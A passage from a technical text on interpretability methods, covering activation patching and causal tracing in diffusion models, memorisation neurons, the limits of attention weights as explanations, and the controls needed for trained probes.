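The two runs start from the same noise, but their pictures diverge after the first step. By step ten of the blue-door run, the layer is processing a half-formed picture with a blue door, so its stored output reflects both the word "blue" and the picture so far. Copying that output into the red-door run transfers information about both. A layer can therefore have a large effect because its output contains information about the picture, even if the layer has little to do with how the network uses the prompt.

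Patching only the first step avoids this problem because both runs start from the same noise. But the remaining steps still use the red-door prompt and may undo the change.

Guidance also affects what a patch transfers, because the model makes one pass with the prompt and another with an empty prompt. In the empty-prompt pass, both runs receive the same text, so any difference in a layer's outputs comes from the pictures. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) patches both passes. Patching only the prompted pass transfers less of the picture, but guidance then amplifies the change (the paper uses a guidance weight of 4.5).

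The experimenter also has to choose how to corrupt the prompt. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of the word of interest, as causal tracing does in language models. Yamamoto and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. If the word "red" is noised, the door might come out white, brown or, by chance, red. A contrasting prompt lets the experimenter check whether the door has turned blue, rather than only whether it is no longer red.

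Some starting noises produce a blue door even when the prompt doesn't mention a colour. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) resample the noise to avoid starting points that already lead to the concept under study, then average over many of the rest. Their results therefore apply to noises that don't favour the concept.

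### Scoring the picture

The most common outcome measure is the CLIP score, the similarity between a CLIP model's embeddings of the image and a caption. It works for any caption without further training. However, it scores the caption as a whole, so changing a door from red to blue may barely affect the score for "a house with a red door", since the rest of the caption still matches. Stable Diffusion 1 also uses a CLIP model as its text encoder, so the measure and the image model may miss the same distinctions.

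CLIP scores have no natural cut-off either. Basu and colleagues set theirs by asking people which restored layers gave pictures faithful to the caption, using ten prompts for each type of attribute. They kept the layers that did so for all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP score, and used the lowest average as the threshold. Ten prompts is a small sample, and the number of layers that count as "causal" depends on the threshold.

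A classifier trained to recognise one property, such as door colour, gives a more specific measurement. But a patched picture may look unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier will still assign it a label.

The newest option is to ask a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, about the patched picture. Sammani and colleagues ask a small one, Qwen-VL-3B, whether the concept is present. Yamamoto and colleagues have GPT-5.6 Luna choose between the two values of the attribute. A forced choice produces an answer even when the picture is only noise, so they also show the model the two unpatched pictures, ask whether the patched one is still coherent, and count incoherent pictures as failures.

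They did not check the judge against human ratings. In another experiment in the paper, the judge marked written answers about pictures, and a second judge model from another company agreed with it more than 90% of the time. This makes it less likely that the marks reflect a quirk of one model, but both models could still make the same mistakes.

### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues used restoration to look for where Stable Diffusion stores knowledge of objects, styles, colours and actions. They wrote 168 captions for objects, 560 each for styles and colours, and 56 for actions, such as "A giraffe eating". They left viewpoint and number out of the main analysis because the unpatched model often got these wrong.

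For each caption, they added noise to the word in question and restored one of the U-Net's 70 layers at every denoising step. They measured the layer's effect as the absolute difference between the CLIP scores of the restored and corrupted images. The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so they compared layers by the restored image's score alone.

Many layers, mostly in the second half of the U-Net, passed the threshold. Which layers passed depended on the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back an artist's style but not objects, colours or actions, while restoring a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, which is surprising because the U-Net receives the prompt through them.

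Basu and colleagues conclude that knowledge is distributed across the U-Net, but their method can't easily distinguish distributed knowledge from the possibility that many layers carry information about the picture. They also noised the entire text embedding and found that restoring certain layers still brought the picture close to the original. They take this to mean that an active causal layer can bypass the prompt. We would expect the same result if restoring those layers at every step feeds the original picture back into the network.

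The text encoder doesn't have this problem because it runs before any picture exists. The only site that passed in the encoder was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, whereas causal tracing in language models had identified MLPs. This site comes immediately after where the noise enters, so restoring it may work partly by undoing the corruption before it spreads.

An editing experiment provides separate evidence for the site. Basu and colleagues' method, Diff-QuickFix, changes only the output matrix W of one self-attention layer. To remove an artist's style, it pairs captions that name the artist with replacement captions that don't, and finds the W that minimises

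Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

Here kᵢ is what the matrix receives at the last subject token of the original caption, vᵢ is what the old matrix W′ outputs for the replacement caption, and λ controls how far W may move. The problem has an exact solution:

W = (λW′ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a second to compute, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods it was compared with. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. In tests of single edits, scores for unrelated concepts hardly changed.

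The same edit in any of the other eleven self-attention layers left the model's behaviour essentially unchanged. The edit's success at the traced layer therefore supports the localisation in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. With ROME in language models, success at the traced layer was only weak evidence of localisation, because edits worked in almost every layer.

### Newer models and a different intervention

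In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single site again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder. They suggest that the site arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder on its own. This fits all the models they tested, but only two of those lacked the site.

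About 5% of the U-Net layers in SD-XL were causal, while causal layers were densely spread through the U-Nets of the Stable Diffusion models. DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong causal layers.

An alternative method, LocoGen, gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Monet" while three adjacent layers receive "a house in the style of painting". If the picture no longer looks like a Monet, those three layers control the style. Testing only adjacent layers reduces the number of possible three-layer sets among SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers from 54,740 to 68. The search starts with small sets and enlarges them until one moves the CLIP score past a threshold.

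LocoGen found a small set of controlling layers in every model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 6 control objects and facts (such as who the British monarch is), and two starting at layer 8 control style. In SD-XL, five layers starting at layer 15 control objects, and three starting at layer 45 control style. DeepFloyd is again the exception, because the location of the controlling layers depends on the prompt as well as the type of attribute. For example, the layers that control "The British Monarch" start at layer 6, and those for "The President of the United States" start at layer 12.

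The apparent contradiction between these results and the 2023 finding that most cross-attention layers don't matter may come from a difference in method. LocoGen removes the artist's name from the input to a few layers but leaves it in the input to the others, so it measures something close to a removal effect. Causal tracing restores one layer while the others still receive a corrupted prompt. The two methods would give these different results if a style depends on several cross-attention layers at once.

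Basu and colleagues say LocoGen measures a "direct effect", which could mislead readers used to language models, because the altered layers still influence the picture through every later layer and denoising step. These layers recompute their output from the current picture using different text, so nothing from another run's picture enters the network. This isolates the prompt's influence better than copying activations does.

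### When a concept can still change

The experiments above alter a component at every step, so they don't show when the component matters. Sammani and colleagues studied timing by switching the prompt partway through generation. They begin with, say, "a realistic photo of a person", change it to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and record the share of starting noises for which the final picture shows an old person. Repeating this for every step gives a curve of insertion success against the step at which the prompt changed. They did this for about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models.

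Colour and global properties such as style, weather, season and time of day became fixed early. Age and gender usually followed in the middle of the process, and accessories later still. Rectified-flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 generally fixed concepts earlier and more abruptly than the older diffusion models. On a time scale from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), the success rate for adding an accessory fell to 50% at 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and at 0.41 in SD-XL.

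The window for changing an image by switching prompts also depended on context. In SD-XL, switching to a prompt with a baby worked at later steps when the scene was a playground than when it was a bus stop, and adding a horse to a living room required an earlier switch than adding a cat. An experimenter who patches a layer only in the last third of the process may therefore find no effect on an attribute because it is already fixed, regardless of the layer's role. It is safer to measure the window for the prompts being used before choosing which steps to patch.

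If inserting a concept late fails, the late steps can't produce it by themselves. Testing whether the early steps are enough requires starting with "old" in the prompt and removing it later. Sammani and colleagues also tried this, but other factors made the results less stable, so they rely on insertion.

### Attribution patching in a diffusion transformer

Patching every component exactly takes even more compute in an image diffusion model than in a language model, because each test requires generating a whole image. Attribution patching would help, but it needs an outcome with a usable gradient, which a judge's verdict on the finished image doesn't provide. Even with a differentiable score, it would require backpropagating through many denoising steps, which can make gradients unstable.

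Yamamoto and colleagues get around this by training the language model Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about the final image from the diffusion model's activations partway through generation. They study Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer with 24 blocks, which they run for 28 steps. For the red and blue doors, the outcome M is the log-probability the language model gives to one answer minus the log-probability it gives to the other, based on the activations in block 20 at step 6.

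The score for each component is the change in its output between the two runs, multiplied by an average gradient:

score = (output on prompt *a* − output on prompt *b*) · average of ∇M

The method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over 32 points on a straight line between the two runs' inputs at step 6. This accounts for some of the curvature that ordinary attribution patching ignores. Scores were computed for 1,375 components (mostly attention heads, split by whether they read from text or image tokens, plus MLPs and biases) and averaged over 16 prompt pairs for each of five attributes.

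To test the ranking, they took 16 new pairs per attribute and replaced the top components' outputs with those from the other run, at all 28 steps and in both guidance passes. A swap succeeded if the picture took on the other run's value for the attribute. For comparison, they also tried random components of the same kinds and a ranking based on a vision-language model applied to the predicted picture at step 6. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps across the five attributes.

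| Components swapped | Random | Ranked from the predicted picture | Ranked from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 56.2 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 38.8 | 65.0 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 58.8 | 81.2 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 86.3 |

Fewer than 3% of the components are enough to change the attribute in most pictures. The results for single attributes are much less certain. For door colour, swapping four components worked in 8 of 16 pairs with the activation-based ranking and 7 of 16 with the other, which is no real difference. The test also used only pairs in which the attribute was clearly visible, so success rates on ordinary prompts may be lower.

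Some of the success probably comes from components that matter for every picture. MLPs in the early blocks, especially block 0, ranked near the top for all attributes, and swapping them at every step may carry over much of the other image. To address this, another experiment trained a small adapter to steer the picture through only eight components. The adapter succeeded in 34% of pictures with the components ranked highest for the target attribute, 17% with those for a different attribute and 8% with random ones. For turning doors blue, the figures were 33%, 25% and 10%. The components are therefore somewhat specific to their attributes, though the advantage is modest for door colour.

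The swap test supports the ranking better than it supports any claim about timing. The scores describe what the reader can detect at step 6, whereas the test changes the components throughout the process and measures the effect on the final image. Yamamoto and colleagues also calculated scores at steps 13 and 21 and found that the heads' contribution from text tokens shrinks over time, which suggests that the network relies less on the prompt at later steps. This agrees with the prompt-switching results, although Yamamoto and colleagues didn't run separate swap tests for those steps.

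*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to learned features. It traces candidate pathways through a diffusion transformer using transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active replacements for a network's MLPs, and then tests those pathways by intervention.

### Can a memorised image be traced to a few neurons?

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which can expose private or copyrighted material. If a few neurons were responsible, a developer could disable them before releasing the model. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek et al., 2024) reported that this was often possible in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and that for many images, disabling a single neuron was enough.

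A neuron's effect on memorisation can be measured without generating a finished image. A memorised prompt leads to the same image from any starting noise, so the network's first noise predictions, minus the starting noise, are unusually similar across different starting noises. For each prompt, the search first sets neurons with abnormally high or low activations to zero, adding more until the similarity falls to a normal level. It then switches them back on, first by layer and then one by one, and identifies as responsible for memorisation only those whose return raises the similarity again.

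Hintersdorf and colleagues searched only the value layers of cross-attention in the first half and middle of the U-Net, which they chose based on preliminary tests. They wrote that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network may carry it out.

*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) found that different subsets of memorised prompts led to very similar sets of neurons, and that pruning those neurons reduced copying in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0. The paper concluded that memorisation occupies a compact part of the model.

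Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), who include all five authors of *Finding NeMo*, dispute this in *Finding DoRI*. They pruned the model with each method, then tried to recover the memorised image by adjusting the original prompt's embedding. They did this for 50 steps, making the pruned model better at removing noise from that image. They counted an image as still memorised if at least one of ten generations scored above 0.7 on SSCD, a similarity measure designed to detect copies.

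| Model and images | Original prompt | Adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, pruned with Wanda (the method from the subspace paper) | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, unpruned model | 0% | 0% |

The adjusted embedding probably doesn't contain the image itself, because the same 50 steps failed to reproduce images that the model hadn't memorised (last row). It took more than 500 steps to reliably reproduce an arbitrary image. After pruning with NeMo, a single step was enough to recover 73% of the memorised images.

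The images were therefore still in the weights, and pruning had only blocked the usual route to them. In the terms used for language models, the neurons have a large removal effect for one prompt, but that doesn't show that they store the image. This fits Hintersdorf and colleagues' description of the neurons as triggers, and counts against the stronger claim that the images are stored in a compact location.

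Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation isn't local, partly because the pruning methods NeMo and Wanda select inconsistent weights. This is weak evidence, since NeMo searches cross-attention value layers and Wanda searches fully connected ones. The weights selected for a single image also change with the embedding used to trigger it, which is stronger evidence. Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success removing images by repeatedly searching for embeddings that still triggered them and fine-tuning the whole model against those embeddings.

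Their evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts. It is also strongest for near-exact copies, because SSCD often fails to detect copying when a model reproduces only part of an image, such as its background.

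## What attention weights show and do not show

Attention weights take far less computation to obtain than patching results, because the model computes them anyway. They are also easy to draw, as lines between words or as a heat map over an image. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how much they explain.

### What an attention weight leaves out

For a head working at position i, the weight on position j is

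aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_k) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ · kᵣ / √d_k)

where q and k are the query and key vectors and r runs over every position the head can attend to. The head then adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O to the residual stream, where vⱼ is the value vector at position j and W_O is the output matrix. The weight is only one factor in each term of that sum.

Suppose an attention head at the final "to" has a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John". If the vector vⱼW_O has length 0.5 for "Mary" and 10 for "John", then "Mary" contributes a vector of length 0.4 and "John" one of length 1. "John" contributes the longer vector, although a plot of the weights would suggest that "Mary" does.

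Attention heads often put large weights on unimportant positions. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the head has no useful information to move. Transformers often put much of it on the first few tokens, regardless of what those tokens mean. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured how average attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it dropped by 87% between distances of 5 and 95 tokens. At exactly 100 tokens, it jumped to 3.7 times its value at 5, because that distance reached the start of the text in the paper's samples.

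An attention weight also applies to a position rather than a word, and by the middle layers the residual stream at each position holds information that earlier heads brought there from other words. A head that attends to the second "John" may therefore be picking up the fact that the name is repeated, not the name itself. The head also leaves everything already in the stream at "to" unchanged and only adds to it, and that addition may be small by comparison.

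An attention weight also does not show whether a head raises or lowers a token's logit. Name movers raise the logit of "Mary" and negative name movers lower it, but both attend to the "Mary" token and have similar attention maps. Later layers can also amplify or cancel what either kind of head adds.

### Weighting by the value vector

One partial repair is to measure the length of the vector that a position actually contributes. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, use this version:

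cᵢⱼ = ‖ Σₕ aʰᵢⱼ vʰⱼ Wʰ_O ‖

The formula sums the vectors from the heads h of one layer before taking the length, so opposite vectors from two heads cancel, as they do in the residual stream.

In the example above, this measure correctly ranks "John" ahead of "Mary". But because it is a length, it has no sign, so a name mover and a negative name mover would get similar scores when measured separately. If two such heads in the same layer were measured together, their contributions could cancel. In a language model, projecting the contribution onto the difference between the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John" recovers the sign, but captures only the direct effect. The measure also still treats positions as if they were words. To address this, some methods trace attention back through all the layers. One of them, attention flow, yields Shapley values under certain assumptions.

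### The dispute of 2019

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. They found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. They could also often rearrange the weights drastically with little change in the output. If very different weights lead to the same answer, the observed weights can't be the only explanation of it.

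Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tested attention weights by setting them to zero. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, summarise the result as mildly favourable, since a weight predicts the effect of removing it, though less well than a gradient does. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, summarise it less favourably, reporting that removing heavily attended tokens often did little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes caused serious failures. Both summaries can be true if attention weights are accurate on average but badly wrong on many individual inputs.

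Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that these results did not rule out attention as an explanation. According to Kadem and Zheng, the reply's main contribution was to separate two qualities people want in an explanation: plausibility, which means that it makes sense to a human reader, and faithfulness, which means that it correctly predicts what interventions will do. If a sentiment classifier attends to emotional words, its attention weights offer a plausible explanation of its output whether or not it relies on those words.

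Jain and Wallace's rearranged weights are also limited evidence against using attention as an explanation. If two positions carry the same information, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output, even though the model needs attention on at least one of them. The same problem arises when two heads can each produce "Mary" alone. Most of these experiments used encoders that classify text, so they don't establish what attention shows in models that generate text.

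### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention over all heads is a common shortcut, but heads differ greatly. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the model Phi-3.5-mini uses a match report to answer a question about an American football match. When the model lists one kicker's field goals, head 4 in layer 19 attends to the three distances in the report. Two other heads attend to words that seem unrelated to the answer.

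Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

1. Take 2,000 training examples, each with a context and the model's response. For each example, hide a random half or so of the context from every head, and record the probability of the original response. Do this 32 times.
2. Give each piece of context a score, Σ θₗₕ Aₗₕ, where Aₗₕ is the attention it receives from head h in layer l while the model writes the response, and θₗₕ is a coefficient for that head.
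3. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible pieces track the recorded probabilities as closely as possible.

Training costs about 64,000 forward passes, once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 predicted the effect of removing words and sentences from new examples about as well as methods that run many removals for each example. It also beat a gradient baseline. Simply averaging the same attention weights did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself.

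Attention weights contain a usable signal about which parts of a prompt matter, but AT2 needs the removals to extract it. A head's coefficient isn't its causal effect, since a head could have a large coefficient because it attends to the same places as another head that influences the answer. AT2 supports claims like "the answer depends on this sentence" but provides little evidence about how the model uses the sentence.

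### Pushing attention towards chosen words

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights directly. They had noticed that function words and punctuation seem to help models retain context, and asked whether more attention to these tokens would help further. They added a constant of up to 2 to the pre-softmax score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in every head and layer.

At the largest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These increases are relative, and the share of all attention that moved was far smaller. They are also surprisingly small, because adding 2 to a token's attention score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before the softmax normalizes the weights.

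Intervening to raise attention mostly did not improve performance. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B gained 2.8 percentage points at 15 tokens and lost 1.5 at 40, for a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so the null results at 40 to 90 tokens may partly be because the intervention did not raise attention at those distances.

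Their results support the claim that the average amount of attention to a class of words is a poor guide to how useful those words are. They do not support the broader conclusion that function tokens matter because of what the model computes at those positions, and not because of the attention they receive. That conclusion can't be right as stated, because anything computed at one position can reach another only through attention. Shifting attention uniformly also disturbs heads that serve other functions, which could hide a benefit from the few heads that do use function words.

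A second piece of their evidence supports the opposite of what they conclude from it. They asked models to recall one of four invented names from earlier in the text, and argue that how much attention declines with distance does not predict which model recalls better. But at 80 tokens, attention had fallen further in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B (90% against 82%), and LLaMA also ranked the right name first less often (58.5% against 84%).

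### Attention and patching on the same model

Konda (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. The study uses a two-layer transformer trained to tell whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 (finitely many rational points) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The input is a list of 128 numbers, a₁ to a₁₂₈, that describe the curve. The numbers at prime positions determine the rest. The model was right about 99% of the time.

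Konda measured the attention each position received from the position that produces the answer. He also copied the residual stream at each position from the run on a rank-0 curve into the run on a rank-1 curve, and recorded how much of the logit gap this closed. The attention figures below come from one head in the first layer.

| Position | Restoration effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
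| a₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| a₇ | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| a₁₁ | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position a₃₁ has the largest effect but gets almost no attention from this head, while a₁₁ gets the most attention and has hardly any effect. Another head could be moving the information from a₃₁, although Konda reports that a₁₁ and a₁₃ receive the most attention across both layers. Large value vectors at a₃₁ could also explain part of the mismatch. The effects are all small and the comparison has no margins of error, so the exact order of the top few positions means little, but the contrast between a₃₁ and a₁₁ is harder to dismiss.

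At a coarser level, attention weights pointed to the right positions. Across 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the rest, which is where the information is, according to the mathematics. Patching gave mostly the same result, though three of its top ten positions were not prime.

### Heat maps for words in a picture

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combine all of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps for a word into a single heat map. Their method, DAAM, enlarges each map to the size of the image and adds them all up:

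D_word(x, y) = Σ (steps, layers, heads) enlarged attention from position (x, y) to the word

To make a binary mask, the method keeps the points where D is at least a set fraction of the map's maximum. Tang and colleagues chose attention over gradients, which would need a backward pass for every pixel through all the steps, and over changing the prompt, because even small changes gave very different pictures.

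"What the DAAM" tested its maps on 200 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 2.0, half of them from prompts with the nouns shuffled into odd combinations. Each mask's score was the area it shared with a hand-drawn outline of the object, divided by the total area the two covered. For common objects, DAAM scored 65% on the ordinary prompts and 61% on the odd ones, while marking the whole picture scored about 20%. Systems trained on labelled outlines scored 75% to 84%. Human raters also judged maps for other kinds of words, typically rating those for verbs and adjectives "good" and those for numerals and adverbs "fair".

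These tests show that the map for "door" usually lands on the door, but not that attention to "door" put it there. The queries come from the picture, so once a region looks like a door, its queries may match the key for "door" regardless of what caused the door to appear. The early steps are more informative about causes, but summing the maps over all steps hides them. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, therefore keep the 30 steps separate. In their Stable Diffusion 1.5 examples, the maps shift early and settle later. Xiao and Legrady also warn that viewers may take such maps as proof of causation.

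One of Tang and colleagues' own experiments shows how much a map can leave out. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to "wooden" while holding every cross-attention map fixed. Both the shovel and the shed turned wooden. Since the prompt enters this network only through keys and values, and the keys affect only the weights, the change must have come through the value vectors. They show only three such cases, but the same reasoning applies to the red door, where swapping "red" for "blue" could change the door's color even if every map stayed the same.

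### The frog that isn't there

Diffusion models sometimes leave out an object named in the prompt. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) shows an example where the prompt mentions a cat and a frog, but only the cat appears in the picture. The attention map for "cat" highlights the cat. The map for "frog" also highlights parts of the picture, even though there is no frog in it. Chefer and colleagues call such maps "misleading and inaccurate".

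Each point in the picture divides its attention among all the tokens, so "frog" always gets some. Heat maps usually scale each word to its own maximum, which makes a faint map look as strong as any other. DAAM's masks have the same weakness because the cut-off is a fraction of the map's own peak, so at least one point always passes. Comparing the unscaled maximum for "frog" with that for "cat" is a simple safeguard.

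Chefer and colleagues then tried to bring the frog back. At each of the early steps, they find the object word whose strongest attention anywhere in the picture is lowest, and compute the loss

L = 1 − (maximum attention to that word)

They shift the half-formed picture slightly in the direction that reduces L before the model continues. In a survey, 65 people compared four methods and chose the pictures made this way 77% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of prompt.

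This is better evidence than an attention map that attention is related to whether an object appears, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The method changes the picture that every other layer also receives, so the frog may return because the changed picture is a better starting point for frogs in general. Testing the weights alone would require raising the attention to "frog" directly and leaving the picture unchanged.

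### Choosing blocks in a diffusion transformer

Zarei and colleagues used value-weighted contributions to look for the blocks that add a given concept to the image in three diffusion transformers, PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). For prompts such as "the Batman walking through a desert", they computed the contribution of the Batman tokens to the image in every block, averaged it over prompts and starting noises, and picked the blocks with the highest scores.

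They then test the choice by intervention, giving the selected blocks a neutral prompt, "a character walking through a desert", while the others still receive the original. This is close to the prompt-swapping method LocoGen, except that they use attention to select the blocks instead of searching for them.

In PixArt-α, a neutral prompt in the top four blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about twelve. In FLUX, swapping the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities more readily than animals.

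They also compared the six blocks chosen by attention contribution with the results of an exhaustive search in PixArt-α, which tried every run of six adjacent blocks. The best run lowered a style-similarity score by 0.081, from 0.848. The blocks chosen by attention lowered it by 0.070, or 86% as much, with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. Attention was therefore a good guide here, though not the best available, and the search was limited to adjacent blocks. The average drop over all the runs would help show how much of this drop any six blocks could produce.

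In FLUX, unlike in PixArt-α, text and image tokens share attention, so by the later blocks the text branch may hold information about the image. Zarei and colleagues replace that branch with activations from a second pass on the neutral prompt. This replacement could carry over image information from that pass as well as the word's absence.

### Confirming what a map suggests

Attention is most trustworthy for ruling things out. If a word's value-weighted contribution is close to zero in every head, at every later position, the word has almost no way to influence the rest of a language model's computation. A map is also a reasonable first look at a broad pattern, such as primes against non-primes, or at a head whose role other experiments have already established. It is a poor basis for ranking individual words or positions. The test to run next depends on what one reads into the map:

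| Reading of the map | Intervention to test it |
|---|---|
| A head at "to" picks out "Mary" by attending to her | Patch only the head's attention weights from the contrast sentence, and keep its value vectors |
| The answer depends on one sentence of a long prompt | Hide that sentence from every head, and measure the fall in the answer's log-probability |
| The word "red" colours the door | Keep the noise and all attention maps, and replace the value vectors at "red" with those for "blue" |
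| A few blocks bring in an artist's style | Give those blocks a prompt without the artist, and do the same to equally many other blocks |

Patching attention weights and value vectors separately distinguishes the effect of where a head attends from the effect of what information it moves. In the apple example, the two sentences are identical up to the second name, so the value vectors at the first "Mary" and "John" are the same in both. Any effect of patching the head through those two positions must therefore come from its weights.

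The test might well fail for the door. The text encoder mixes information between words before the image network receives them, so the vector for "door" may already contain information from "red". If so, replacing the values at "red" alone would leave the door red, and turning it blue would require replacing the values at "door" too.

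## What trained probes show and do not show

A trained probe can show whether the vector for "door" already contains information from "red". According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to recover syntactic categories, sentence length and similar properties from a layer's activations. A probe's accuracy is evidence only of association.

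### Training a probe

To test the vector for "door", an experimenter would:

1. Choose a site. Here it is the text encoder's output at "door". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the residual stream as the most common site in language models, but people also probe the outputs of heads and MLPs, or SAE features. When no single position is the obvious choice, they average over several. In an image network, the site includes the denoising step.
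2. Write a few thousand prompts and label each with the colour of the door.
3. Freeze the network and fit the probe. Most probes are linear, ŷ = softmax(Wz + b), where z is the activation vector and training adjusts only W and b.
4. Test the probe on new prompts, holding out whole sentence patterns so that the test set contains no near-copies of the training set.
5. Compare the score with controls, and repeat at other sites to see where the property is easiest to read.

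The labels determine what a high score means. If every prompt mentions only one colour, the labels for "the colour of the door" and "a colour somewhere in the prompt" are identical, so a high score doesn't show which one the probe detects. The training set therefore needs prompts such as "a red house with a blue door".

Very different linear-probe weights can fit the same labels, so a probe's weights are not necessarily the direction in which the network stores the property. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, fitted a logistic-regression probe for true and false statements with four strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. But only 7% of the SAE features that ranked in the top 30 under either the strongest penalty or no penalty did so under both.

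### Selectivity and other controls

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels, including meaningless ones. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, called a control task. The experimenter gives each word a random label, keeps that label fixed wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The activations can't represent a property that the experimenter has just made up, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Then

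selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose the real task is to tell singular nouns from plural ones, using 1,000 nouns that all appear in both the training and the test sentences. An MLP probe that memorises the random labels of 800 nouns and guesses the rest scores 80% plus half of 20%, or 90%, on the control task. A linear probe that memorises only 200 scores 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. The full results might be:

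| Probe | Singular or plural | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| MLP | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The MLP is more accurate, but it does nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its 95% is weak evidence that the activations represent number. The linear probe's 92% is better evidence. Low selectivity makes a probe's result inconclusive, but it doesn't show that the property is absent.

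A simpler control shuffles the labels among the training examples. This is a weaker test because memorising the label of one example does not help the probe with a new one, so even a very flexible probe will score close to chance on new examples.

Neither control rules out that the probe is using something obvious in the input. To test for that, the experimenter can train a predictor on the input itself, or train the same probe on a network with random weights. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) trained probes to predict the viewing direction from eight frozen vision models, using rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere whose centres stay at the same pixels as the camera moves. For the diffusion transformer PixArt-α, the average error was 4.5° at camera positions like those used in training. The input baseline, a small network given only measurements of the spheres and their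 shadows, did better, with an error of 2.4°.

The PixArt-α probe and the measurement-based network performed differently only at camera positions well outside the training range, where the probe's error was 6.5° and the network's was 63° (guessing gives 90°). The probe must therefore be using more than those particular measurements. On scanned household objects, however, the probe's error outside the training range was above 90°.

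### Decodable, used and controllable

The repeated name in the apple sentence is decodable at layer 8 of a language model, at the final word "to", if a probe there can identify it as "John". The model uses this information if removing it makes "Mary" less likely. The information is controllable if changing it from "John" to "Mary" makes the model answer "John".

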